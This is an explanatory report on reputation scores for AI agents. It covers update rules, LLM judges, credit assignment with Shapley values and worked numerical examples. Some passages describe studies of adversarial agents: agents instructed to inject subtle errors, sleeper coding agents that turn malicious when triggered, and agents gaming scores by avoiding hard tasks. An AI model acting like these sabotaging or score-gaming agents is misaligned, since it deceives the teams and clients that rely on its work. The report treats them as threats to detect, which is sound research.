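# Reputation scores for AI agents, and the use of a language model as judge to update them

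## What a reputation score for an AI agent is

A reputation score for an AI agent is a number that stays with the agent from task to task and rises or falls with evidence about its conduct. People, programs and other agents use it to decide how far to rely on that agent. Common names include "trust", "credit" and "credibility" score, but the designs differ less than the names. A grader evaluates the agent's work, a formula converts the grade into a change in the score, and the new score affects what happens next. In many recent systems, the grader is a language model.

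In this report, an agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often with tools such as a web browser and some memory of earlier work. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. Several agents that share tasks, exchange messages or trade with one another form a multi-agent system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. Agents also interact with agents that belong to strangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents now act together on the web while people know little about what they do, and lists agent identities and reputation systems among the resulting research priorities.

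Grading all this work by hand would be slow and expensive, so a language model can act as the judge. The judge receives a task, an answer and marking instructions, and returns a grade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to explain its reasoning before giving the number. A judge can also pick the better of two answers, or mark an answer against a reference solution. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), judges agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, though only in some studies. The grade for a single task contributes to a reputation only once a system records it under the agent's name and keeps it for later use.

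### The cycle

Every reputation system for AI agents runs the same five steps: identify the agent, observe it doing a task, evaluate its work, update its score, and use the score. Suppose a user sends mathematics questions to a team of five agents, A to E, and E is often wrong. This example simplifies the system that Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) built in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*.

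**Identify.** The system has to know that an answer came from E and not from C. A label is enough inside one program, but strangers need stronger proof of identity. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which an authority gives each agent a certificate, so that the agent can sign its records cryptographically. They concede that a signature proves where a record came from, but not that the record is true.

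**Observe.** The system keeps the question, the five answers and any messages the agents sent each other. Its designers decide how much of the work to monitor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to agents, distinguishes checking the final result from tracking the work continuously, which takes more resources but suits long or critical tasks.

**Evaluate.** The judge grades the team's final answer. Because five agents worked on it, the judge also reads their messages and estimates how much each agent contributed to the result. This estimate is the agent's contribution score. Other evaluators can grade some kinds of work. For example, a test suite can check code, and a human expert can review a contract.

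**Update.** All five agents start at 0.5 because nothing is known about them yet. After each team answer, scores rise for agents that contributed to a good answer and fall for agents that caused a bad one. An update rule determines the size of the change. The judge doesn't have to do this calculation. In the negotiation experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), one scoring method limits the language model to counting specified events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score. Each agent in those experiments also keeps private records about its counterparts, so the same agent can have a different standing with each of them.

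The scores can be used to weight the agents' votes. Suppose that after some weeks E's score has fallen to 0.2 and the other four agents' scores have risen to 0.6. On the next question, A and B answer 42, C and E answer 40, and D answers 44. A simple vote ends in a tie between 42 and 40. If each vote is weighted by its agent's score, 42 wins by 1.2 to 0.8. E stays on the team, but its mistakes carry less weight. The judge then grades this answer, and the cycle starts again.

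The experiment was harsher than the example, since three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Using small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with the links between agents redrawn at random for each question, Ebrahimi and colleagues report 65% accuracy without the scores and 75.5% with them. This is a real gain, but the conditions were favourable because the judge was a stronger model than the agents and the researchers assumed that the model which merges the answers is trustworthy.

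### Four uses of the score

Besides weighting answers, as in the example, a score can help decide which agent gets the next task. In *DART* (2026), a task-sharing design, each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, a skill profile and a current workload. The skill profile and workload matter because the most reliable agent may be the wrong specialist or already busy. Reputations can also guide this choice without a central allocator. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent consults its own table of reputations when it looks for help. The table combines the agent's own experience with reports from peers, and the merging rule keeps those reports from overwhelming what the agent has seen itself.

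A third use is to restrict permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for agents with low scores, and little intervention for agents with high ones. A sudden drop in score should cancel an agent's access at once, including access it has passed on to others. In health care or critical infrastructure, the framework would give even high-scoring agents access for only one task at a time, with human approval where appropriate.

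The fourth use is to help a buyer decide which agent to trust. The buyer has usually never dealt with the agent or seen it earn its record. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes public registries that already collect ratings buyers could use. These registries are built on ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agent identity and feedback. A buyer still has to decide how much reputation is enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses "reputation" for the public history and "trust" for the private threshold that each client sets, so the same score may be high enough for translating a menu but too low for moving money.

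### A layered design

A single number works badly for these uses once agents do several kinds of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a more elaborate design for markets in software work. The bottom layer stores bulky evidence in ordinary files and cryptographic fingerprints of it on a blockchain, so that no operator can delete a bad record unnoticed. Task owners, agents and verifiers do business in the top layer, and the reputation services sit between the two.

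Those services begin with an evidence event, which records the agent, the task, the method of verification, the outcome, the strength of the verification and the time. It also has a field for later disputes or penalties. Verification is ranked by strength, so an automated scan of the code counts for less than running tests, and tests count for less than a hostile expert review. The events go onto reputation cards, one for each kind of work. A policy engine then uses the relevant card to rank candidates, set their access and decide how closely to check them. It can also require collateral, which an agent forfeits for poor work.

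In their example of how the cards are used, a client needs an audit of a financial contract that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success under automated tests. Agent β has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with 88% success, but also 30 security audits with 85% success under expert review. A single overall score would probably favour α. The policy engine excludes α's debugging card and ranks β higher, because α's security card lists only ten audits, all checked by automated scanners.

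The choice to separate the cards seems right, but although a finer card holds more relevant evidence, it holds less of it. Thirty audits at 85% leave a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, against two or three points for α's 500 debugging tasks. Chishti and colleagues illustrate their proposal with invented figures and report no trial of it. They leave open how to measure the strength of a verification, on which much of the scheme depends. They also have no settled answer to the cold start, the period in which a new agent has too little history for its score to mean much.

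### Benchmarks, credentials and training rewards

A reputation score is a record of what one agent did in the tasks it was given, while a benchmark result measures how a model performs on a fixed test. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers about performance. In the team experiment, the honest and hostile agents ran on the same model, so any benchmark of that model would have rated them equally, and they could be told apart only by their conduct.

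A credential attests to something about an agent, such as who owns it or what it may do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates about agents, which could cover the tools an agent can reach or the autonomy its user has authorised. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, an early draft of a technical standard from the company Nomotic, keeps credentials and reputation scores in separate fields. An agent with a fully verified identity may have a score of 0.30 because it has behaved badly, while one whose affiliation is only asserted may have 0.85. A permission differs from both because it is a decision that someone makes, perhaps after considering the credential and the score.

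Some people would rely mainly on vetting. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, doubts that filters can catch every harmful agent and argues that institutions should approve trustworthy ones in advance, based on who built them and how they handle data. Riley has an interest in this approach, as the head of an organisation that runs such a registry. Vetting can be used before an agent has any record, but it cannot take into account how the agent behaves later.

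A reputation score is most likely to be confused with the reward used in training, because the same judge can supply both numbers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical study of language models as judges, distinguishes using them to evaluate performance from using them to improve models, where the judge's output serves as reward or feedback during training. A training reward changes the model, while a reputation score changes how others treat the agent and leaves the model as it was. The vocabulary can add to the confusion, since Ebrahimi and colleagues call the team's grade a "reward" and say that the system "learns" the scores, even though their update formula changes only the scores.

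### The comparison with consumer credit

Hood explicitly models agent scoring on credit bureaus, and much of the comparison holds. In both cases, a third party gathers evidence from many sources under a stable identifier and uses its own formula to reduce it to a number, which someone else uses to make a decision. Several providers may score the same subject differently. New agents also resemble young borrowers, who have little credit history rather than a bad one, and Hood recommends that new agents start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60.

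The comparison with credit scores is weakest on evidence. A bank can confirm a missed payment from its records, but whether an agent wrote a good legal summary is a matter of judgement, often made by a language model that can be wrong. The subject of the score is also less stable than a borrower, because an operator can replace the model behind an agent's name overnight, run a thousand copies of it, or abandon a damaged name and register a new one. The draft accounts for some of this by recommending that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when an agent makes a purchase, a much stricter limit than mortgage lenders use. Hood expects the credit bureaus' systems for regulation and disputes to transfer naturally to agents, but this is a company's hope, and the document still has only a placeholder for the method of computing the score.

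One way around the problem that an agent can change is to score the people behind it. Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026) reports the launch of a commercial "Agent TrustScore" that combines the agent's identity, its authorisation and the histories of its operator and the person it acts for. This is closer to a real credit score, but it is less a record of the agent's own work.

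### Where the idea comes from, and its two jobs

The general public first encountered reputation scores in online markets in the late 1990s. After each sale on eBay, buyer and seller could rate one another +1, 0 or −1, and the site showed the running total beside each screen name. Peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchanged files directly, then needed a way to keep such records without a central company. Researchers on multi-agent systems worked on reputation for software agents long before language models. *Σ-Mem* (2026) traces a line from REGRET (2001), which considered social ties and context, through FIRE (2004), which combined several sources of trust, to TRAVOS (2006), which used past dealings to estimate the probability that a partner would prove trustworthy. Hu and colleagues object that existing reputation systems mostly suit human users or networked devices, and often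 miss how much an agent's reliability varies with its prompt, tools and task.

The seller ratings served two purposes. They informed buyers, who otherwise could not tell careful sellers from careless ones and would pay both the same. They also gave sellers a reason to behave well, since future customers would see their ratings. With people, these purposes go together so naturally that there is little need to separate them.

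For AI agents, informing others and giving the agent a reason to behave well are separate jobs. To inform others, a score only has to predict conduct, and the agent need not know that the score exists. In the team experiment, the agents never see their contribution scores, as a precaution against gaming. Agent E in the example therefore keeps making mistakes at the same rate, and the team improves because the others' answers count for more. For a score to give the agent a reason to behave well, the agent must know about it, have some stake in later tasks, and act differently as a result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that this will happen because a damaged reputation would cut an agent's future earnings. This argument is based on how markets work, and it may apply better to the owner than to the agent. A program that starts each task with no memory of the last has no obvious stake in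 its record, but the owner who collects the fees does, and can rewrite the agent's instructions or change its model. The two jobs also call for opposite policies on secrecy, because an agent that cannot see how it is scored has a harder time gaming the score but also has less reason to improve.

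## How one task changes a score

An update rule computes an agent's new score from its old score and the verdict, which is the judge's grade for the agent's latest task. In the simplest case, the verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Most designs use a rule from one of three families, which can give quite different scores for the same record. We assume for now that every verdict is correct, to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of a bad judge.

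An exponential moving average shifts the score part of the way towards the latest verdict:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × verdict

The designer chooses the weight w, a number between 0 and 1. At w = 0.1, a pass raises a score of 0.5 to 0.55 and a failure lowers it to 0.45.

The Beta rule, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online markets, counts instead. For an agent with r passes and s failures:

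score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 act like one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, so a new agent starts at 1/2.

A multiplicative rule multiplies the old score by an update factor, for example 1.1 after a pass and 0.9 after a failure, and usually caps the result at 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues use such a rule in the team experiment. The table shows how all three rules score one record of eight passes and two failures.

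| Task | Verdict | Moving average (w = 0.1) | Beta rule | Multiplicative (1.1 and 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | pass | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 2 | pass | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 3 | pass | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 4 | failure | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | pass | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 6 | pass | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 7 | pass | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 8 | pass | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
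| 9 | failure | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 10 | pass | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The agent passed 80% of its tasks and ended with a score of 0.68 under the moving average, 0.75 under the Beta rule and 0.87 under the multiplicative rule. A client who requires 0.7 would turn it away under the moving average and hire it under the other two. The moving average is low because the starting value of 0.5 still makes up 35% of the score after ten tasks (0.9 to the tenth power). The Beta rule's imaginary pass and failure have a similar effect, but it fades as tasks accumulate, so 800 passes and 200 failures give 0.799. The multiplicative score does not converge to 0.80.

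The order of the verdicts also affects the score under some rules. The moving average would have been 0.74 if both failures had come first and 0.64 if both had come last. The Beta rule gives 0.75 either way. Under the multiplicative rule, order matters only if the score reaches the cap. If both failures had come last, the eighth pass would have raised the score to 1.07, but the cap would have limited it to 1, and the two failures would then have lowered it to 0.81.

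### What the weight on new evidence controls

Under a moving average, a new verdict has weight w in the score, and every later task multiplies that weight by 1 − w. At w = 0.1, a verdict loses half its weight after about 6.6 tasks and has about 4% left after 30. This suits AI agents, because an old model's successes are weak evidence of how well its replacement will perform.

The price is noise. Take an agent whose true pass rate p never changes, with verdicts that are independent of one another. Once the starting value has faded, the variance of the score before a task must equal the variance after it. The old score contributes (1 − w)² times its own variance and the new verdict contributes w² × p(1 − p). Solving for the variance gives

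variance of the score = p(1 − p) × w / (2 − w)

For p = 0.8 and w = 0.1, the variance is 0.0084, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.09. The score therefore fluctuates, much of the time between 0.7 and 0.9, even though the agent never gets better or worse. A longer history doesn't reduce this noise, and even after ten thousand tasks the score is as noisy as a plain average of the last 19.

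Suppose a second agent has a true pass rate of 0.7. Its score also fluctuates, so the worse agent has the higher score roughly a quarter of the time. A smaller weight makes this rarer, but the score then takes longer to reflect a real change. At w = 0.02, the standard deviation falls to 0.04 and the half-life rises to 34 tasks. At w = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.17 and the half-life is two tasks.

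The right weight for a new task depends on how often the agent changes. A small weight suits an agent that its owner rarely updates, while an agent whose prompt and tools change weekly needs a larger one. The scoring system usually has no information about how often an agent changes.

### Counting evidence with the Beta rule

The Beta rule comes from a statistical model. Suppose the agent has a fixed but unknown probability p of passing a task, and that before any evidence every value of p is equally likely. After r passes and s failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s. This gives a beta distribution with mean (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). Jøsang and Ismail give the example of seven good outcomes and one bad one, for which the mean is 8/10.

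The rule looks very different from a moving average, but a little algebra brings them together. If the agent has already done n tasks, the Beta rule can be rewritten as

new score = old score + (verdict − old score) / (n + 3)

The score is a moving average that gives each new verdict less weight as evidence accumulates. The first verdict has a weight of 1/3, the tenth 1/12, and the 501st 1/503. Averaging out the noise like this makes sense as long as the agent stays the same. That assumption is built into the model, which ElSalamouny et al. (2009) describe as static, with one fixed success probability for each party.

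The Beta score assumes that an agent's pass rate stays constant, which can be badly wrong. An agent that passed 400 of its first 500 tasks has a Beta score of 0.80. If its owner then switches to a cheaper model that passes only 40% of tasks, the score takes about 500 more tasks to fall to 0.6. A moving average that gives each new result a weight of 0.1 would fall that far in about seven tasks.

Jøsang and Ismail addressed this problem by adding a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before each new verdict, the system multiplies the stored counts of passes and failures by λ. In one of their examples, a party receives 25 favourable ratings and then 25 unfavourable ones. Its final score is a neutral 0.5 without forgetting and 0.14 with λ = 0.9.

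Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. When λ = 0.9, the stored count of passes can never exceed ten, so an agent that has never failed can score at most 11/12, or about 0.92. If the system forgets everything except the last verdict, the maximum is 2/3. No agent on either system could meet a client's requirement of 0.95.

The stored counts can be fractional, so the system can record a judge's grade of 7 out of 10 as 0.7 of a pass and 0.3 of a failure. It can also multiply both parts by a weight, which Jøsang and Ismail suggest basing on the value of the transaction. Suppose an agent does 50 trivial jobs well and then fails a large one. Without weights, its score is 51/53, or 0.96. If each trivial job has a weight of 0.1 and the large one a weight of 10, its score is 6/17, or 0.35. The weighted score is surely more useful to a client with another large job to assign, although the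 weights are a matter of choice.

### Multiplicative rules sort agents

With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, a pass followed by a failure leaves the score lower than it began, even though each changes it by 10%. A pass raises a score of 0.5 to 0.55, and the failure then removes 10% of that larger number, 0.055, leaving 0.495. In general, a gain of g followed by a loss of g multiplies the score by (1 + g)(1 − g) = 1 − g², which is below 1. At 10% the loss per pair is only 1%, but if an agent alternated between passing and failing for 100 tasks, its score would fall from 0.50 to 0.30.

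So an agent has to pass more than half its tasks just to stand still. Over n tasks with pass rate p, the rule multiplies the score by 1.1 about pn times and by 0.9 about (1 − p)n times. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, in which each pass adds 0.0953 and each failure subtracts 0.1054. The two balance when

p = 0.1054 / (0.0953 + 0.1054) ≈ 0.525

The score climbs to its cap if an agent's pass rate is above this break-even rate of 52.5%, and decays towards zero if it is below. If an agent passes 80% of its tasks, its score grows by about 5.7% per task on average and rises from 0.5 to the cap in about 13 tasks. An agent that passes 60% takes about 46 tasks. After reaching the cap, the weaker agent's score dips more often, but both scores stay near the cap most of the time. An agent that passes 50% loses half its score about every 138 tasks on average.

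A multiplicative score is therefore a poor estimate of a pass rate. It separates agents with pass rates above a break-even rate from those below it, and the designer sets that rate by choosing the factors, perhaps without noticing. Factors of 1.05 and 0.8 put the break-even rate at 82%. With those factors, the score of the agent in the table would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.47, and it would have approached zero over more tasks at the same pass rate.

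This may be what the designer wants for weighting votes in a team, since it gradually removes the influence of members that fall short. It is less suitable for a buyer who wants to know how often an agent fails. The extremes also cause problems. At the cap, an agent with a thousand straight passes has the same score as one that has just reached it, and a single failure takes both to 0.9. Near zero, recovery is slow: an agent at 0.01 needs 42 passes in a row to get back above 0.5. A minimum score shortens the recovery but leaves bad agents with some influence.

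### Slow to earn, quick to lose

Some designers lower an agent's score more for a failure than they raise it for a pass, usually because the harm from one hostile act can outweigh the benefit of many good ones. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teams of coding agents that may contain a sleeper agent, which behaves well until a trigger appears and then turns malicious.

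In this system, a small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends another. When an instruction looks doubtful or harmful, a jury of other agents votes on whether to block it, and each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The result then changes the trust score through a weighted Beta rule. A safe result adds 1 to a count α, and an unsafe result adds a penalty factor Ψ to a count β. Trust is α/(α + β). For critical tasks, the system scales up both additions. If trust falls below about 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of the old memory.

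Li and colleagues say only that Ψ is much greater than 1. With Ψ = 10, consider an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes and whose mistakes count as unsafe. If a share p of its results are safe, its trust settles at

p / (p + 10(1 − p))

An agent that is safe 99% of the time settles at a trust score of 0.91, one at 95% settles at 0.66, and one at 90% settles at 0.47. An agent at 80% settles at 0.29, which is low enough for removal. To hold a score of 0.8, an agent needs 40 safe results for every unsafe one.

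A failure lowers trust even more when it comes early, so new agents are penalized most, whatever their quality. DynaTrust starts agents at a trust of 1.0. If that starting score counts as one passed task, the agent in the table keeps its perfect trust for three tasks, fails the fourth, drops to 4/14, or 0.29, and is excluded. If the same failure came after 60 safe results, its trust would drop only to 0.86.

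The practical effect depends on how often honest work triggers the alarm. In the experiments, DynaTrust flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. At that rate, with Ψ still at 10, an honest agent's score would settle at a safe 0.82. But a single false alarm during an agent's first four tasks would be enough to remove it, and the chance of at least one in that time is about 8.5%. The system would therefore remove roughly one honest newcomer in twelve. The published false-positive rate counts flagged harmless tasks, not removed honest agents, so it can't confirm or refute this estimate.

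Wrongly removing an agent from a coding team does modest harm, because the replacement has the same abilities and only the memory is lost. In a market where agents belong to different owners, an owner would lose the agent's accumulated reputation under the same rule because of one bad day.

Li and colleagues tested the system in four multi-agent frameworks with five language models, using five ordinary programming problems for every adversarial prompt. Overall, it stopped 92.4% of attacks, against 48.7% for AgentShield, a defence that audits each interaction separately. The agents completed 84.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.4% with no defence. A zero-tolerance version, which isolated an agent at its first violation, stopped 94.8% of attacks, but the agents completed only 66.5% of harmless tasks.

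When Li and colleagues removed the trust history and kept the rest of the system, it stopped fewer attacks and raised more false alarms with every model. This is decent evidence for remembering an agent's conduct and for not excluding an agent over one incident. However, they did not compare Ψ with a symmetric rule, so the experiment can't show whether Ψ's asymmetry helped.

The sleeper agent in the case study also took many turns to lose enough trust to be removed. The study ran for 100 turns with 20 attacks. The agent's trust fell sharply at turn 7 and again at turn 34, partly recovered each time, and crossed the threshold only at turn 69, when it stood at 0.226. Until then, the jury could block individual instructions, but the agent remained for 62 turns after its first attack. A higher penalty would have removed it sooner, but it would also have removed more honest agents.

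### What one number hides

In the table's Beta column, the score is 0.75 after two tasks, after six and after ten. A buyer who sees only the score can't tell these cases apart. With two passes and no failures, the beta distribution puts 95% of its weight between 0.29 and 0.99, so the agent could fail most tasks or almost none. With eight passes and two failures, the range is 0.48 to 0.94. With 750 passes and 250 failures, it would be about 0.72 to 0.78.

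The Beta rule stores two counts, so a system can calculate a range of plausible success rates for each agent and publish it or rank agents by its lower end. Moving averages and multiplicative rules normally store one number, which isn't enough to calculate the range unless the system also keeps a count of tasks. The range accounts only for chance variation in the results, and it assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones and that the agent has not changed.

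*SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026), a method for choosing which agents should answer a query, makes an agent's score depend on how many interactions it has had. The method takes a moving average of how well the agent followed its instructions, minus penalties for false statements, unsafe tool use, leaked data and obeying malicious instructions. It then multiplies the result by 1 − e^(−n/ς), where n is the number of interactions and ς is a constant. With ς = 10, an agent whose score before this multiplication is 0.8 gets 0.15 after two interactions, 0.51 after ten and 0.79 after fifty.

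This stops a newcomer from reaching the top on two lucky results. But it also gives low scores to agents with too few results to judge, so a score of 0.15 may mean that an agent is unknown or that it is bad. A system that picks agents by score will give the unknown agent few chances to show what it can do. Showing the score and the range separately would avoid the confusion.

The experiments show little about how well the correction works. Across 500 runs the average trust score was 0.406 and the lowest was 0.400, so trust can hardly have changed in most runs. Jamshidi also reports a correlation of 0.98 between trust and the quality of decisions, but that measure of quality includes trust. Comparisons with other selection methods test the whole system rather than the correction alone. The system's accuracy of 84.2% was practically the same as the 84.0% from activating every agent, although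 it was faster and had a lower risk score.

A single score also doesn't show what kinds of task it is based on, which is why Chishti and colleagues proposed separate reputation cards. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each agent an overall reputation and ten skill scores, for abilities such as navigation or understanding instructions. All are moving averages, and a task changes only the scores for the skills it needed.

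The simulation by Qi and colleagues produced little evidence about each agent's individual skills. It had 250 task assignments for 20 agents, and each task involved two to four of ten skills, so each agent was observed only 2.5 to 5 times per skill on average. Unsurprisingly, the skill profiles stayed almost as even as they were at the start. They nevertheless see specialisation, because four agents ended with the same strongest skill. A group of at least four would be likely even if each agent got its strongest skill at random.

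Task difficulty is harder to deal with. Suppose agent X passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and four-fifths of its tasks are hard. Agent Y takes only easy tasks and passes 90% of them. X's overall pass rate is 67% and Y's is 90%, so every rule in the table will tend to rank Y higher, even though X is better at easy tasks, the only kind both agents take. This gives Y's owner an incentive to keep refusing hard tasks.

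Weighting tasks by value or importance doesn't solve this. If hard tasks get triple weight, X's failures on them count triple too, and its weighted pass rate falls to 63%. A fairer rule would compare each result with what other agents achieve on similar tasks, so that a pass on a hard task raises the score more and a failure lowers it less. The system would then need a reliable estimate of difficulty, and enough agents attempting comparable tasks to produce one.

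### Designs that add delay, cost or difficulty

Recent designs do add more than pass or fail. Qi and colleagues feed their moving average a mix of quality and speed:

task score = α × quality + δ × (1 − time taken / deadline)

where α and δ add up to 1. An agent that finishes exactly on the deadline gets nothing for speed, and one that takes half the time gets half marks. The mix makes the reputation harder to read. With α = 0.7, perfect work delivered at the last minute scores 0.70, and so does work of quality 0.7 delivered in 30% of the time. A client checking a legal contract would much prefer the perfect work.

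In the design, agents based on GPT-4 do the tasks, and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) assign the tasks and record the scores. Qi and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of household tasks, and the success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last. All agents began with a reputation of 0.5 and finished between 0.43 and 0.56, with an average of 0.488, which is puzzling because 87% of tasks succeeded.

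Late delivery does not seem to explain this, because Qi and colleagues describe their average quality of 0.82 as already including delay. A moving average that starts at 0.5 and takes in scores averaging 0.82 must rise. Their worked example also gives three agents reputations of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84 in rounds 31 and 32, although they report that no agent ended above 0.56 and none crossed 0.8. Either some of the numbers come from different set-ups or the system did not apply the rule as published. In either case, these results can't establish that adding delay makes reputation a better guide.

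*DART* builds on the same approach but penalizes lateness less harshly. An agent loses nothing unless it misses the deadline, and then the penalty is proportional to how late it is. The performance score for each task is the sum of success, quality as graded by GPT-4o, a check against the specification, and the match between the agent's skills and the task, minus the lateness penalty. The rule then subtracts two further penalties, one for the agent's lifetime failure rate and one for its average "anomaly" over its last few tasks. The result enters a moving average.

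A single failed task counts several times in the formula, as a failure, usually as low quality, as a failed check, and through both penalties. The rule therefore treats failure and success asymmetrically, even though it looks like an ordinary average. The five weights in the performance score add up to 1, but one of them applies to lateness, which can only lower the score, so even a perfect, punctual agent can't reach 1. If the weights were equal, its maximum score would be 0.8. The best group of agents in the simulation leveled off at 0.80, which may reflect the formula as much as their work.

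*DART* considers a task's difficulty when it sets an agent's payment, but not when it updates the agent's reputation. An agent that takes complex tasks earns more for each one, but its score still drops when it fails. The tests can't show how much harm this does, because the researchers gave every 150-task run equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks to keep difficulty from affecting the results.

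Cost also affects the payment. The stated aim is to reward economical use of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, but the formula as printed adds token consumption to the reward. Jamshidi's method also leaves computing cost out of the trust score, and deducts it when choosing a group of agents. Keeping cost out of the score seems better, because a client can look up a price separately but can't recover an agent's accuracy from a score that includes price.

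*DART* reports success rates for versions of the system with parts switched off, each run five times. Allocating tasks by skill alone gave 89.1% success. Adding reputation gave 90.4%, but the standard deviations were about two points, so the difference could easily be chance. The full system reached 93.3%, a more convincing gain over skill alone. The tests removed whole modules, such as anomaly detection, rather than single terms, so the contribution of the lateness penalty remains unknown.

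They also put three malicious agents among 19 honest ones. Starting in round 30, the malicious agents corrupted 100%, 70% and 60% of their outputs, respectively. The system removed them in rounds 32, 41 and 50, and removed no honest agents. It based the removals on the average anomaly over the last five tasks, not on the reputation score, so the result is stronger evidence that a short-term alarm works than that a long-term reputation score does.

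In further simulations, the alarm's settings involved the same trade-off as the weight in a moving average. The alarm caught malicious agents after 6.1 rounds when it averaged over three tasks, and after 48 when it averaged over twenty. Lowering its threshold to 0.35 shortened detection to 7.3 rounds, but 13.2% of quarantines were false. At thresholds of 0.55 and above, no quarantines were false, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds.

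## How a judge divides credit within a team

The update rules above require a verdict on each agent, but a team usually gives one answer. If five agents discuss a question and get it wrong, the grade doesn't show which of them caused the mistake. Giving every member the team's grade would be simple, but agents who always work together would then keep equal scores. Reshuffling the teams would eventually separate the scores, because a bad agent would be on failing teams more often, but this takes many tasks. A faster method has to divide the credit or blame for each result among the members before it updates their scores.

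### The Shapley value

Game theory's standard way to divide a joint result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the team's result when that agent joins, taken over every possible order of members joining one at a time. The order matters because the change depends on who is already on the team.

Suppose agents A, B and C each draft an answer to a legal question. A fixed rule merges the drafts, and a grader marks the merged answer from 0 to 1. Alone, A's draft would get 0.6, B's 0.4 and C's 0. A and B together would get 0.8, A and C 0.4, B and C 0.4, and all three 0.7.

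| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.33 | −0.07 |

Before rounding, the three averages add up to the team's grade of 0.7. C's value is negative because its draft makes the merged answer worse whenever A's draft is already in it.

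With more agents, it is easier to go through groups than orders. If v(S) is the grade that a group S would get, then in a team of N agents

value of agent i = sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the sum is 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.3, which again gives 0.43.

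A method that needs less computation removes each agent once and measures how much the full team's grade drops. In the example, this gives A 0.3, B 0.3 and C −0.1. The shares add up to only 0.5, and A gets no more than B although A's draft is better. Duplicated work causes a worse problem. If two agents hand in the same perfect answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. The Shapley value would split the credit equally between them.

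Shapley showed that his method is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole result, agents that always make the same difference to the result get equal shares, an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing, and an agent's shares in two tasks add up to its share in the two combined.

### Why conversation makes the calculation impractical

The number of possible groups doubles with every new member. A team of five has 31, and a team of 20 has more than a million. Grading every group is manageable for a small team whose members work separately, because the system can store their answers, merge them again for each group, and grade the results.

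If the agents talk to one another, the stored answers are no longer enough. Suppose C persuades A to change its answer. To find out what A would have said without C, the system would have to run the conversation again without C. For five agents, this means 25 extra conversations per question, one for each smaller group of at least two. Because a language model gives different answers on different runs, running each of these conversations only once would give a noisy estimate.

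Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use Shapley values only when the agents don't communicate and a fixed formula merges their answers. In all other cases, a language model estimates the shares.

### The judge's estimate, step by step

Every agent starts with a score of 0.5, as in the earlier example. After the agents exchange messages and settle on their answers, a coordinator (another small language model) reads all the answers and the current scores and writes the team's answer. The coordinator has no formula for how much weight to give a score of 0.6 compared with one of 0.4.

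The judge grades the team's answer from −1 to 1, and this grade is the reward. If the question has a known correct answer, the judge sees it. The judge then sets the contribution scores, which add up to 1. The message log helps here, because it shows which agents changed their answers after hearing from someone else. Each agent's score then changes by the rule

new score = old score × (1 + 0.1 × contribution × reward)

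The value 0.1 comes from the conference slides of Ebrahimi and colleagues. The table uses invented contributions for a team of five that gives one good answer, with a reward of 1, and one bad answer, with a reward of −1.

| Agent | Contribution to the success | Score after it | Contribution to the failure | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
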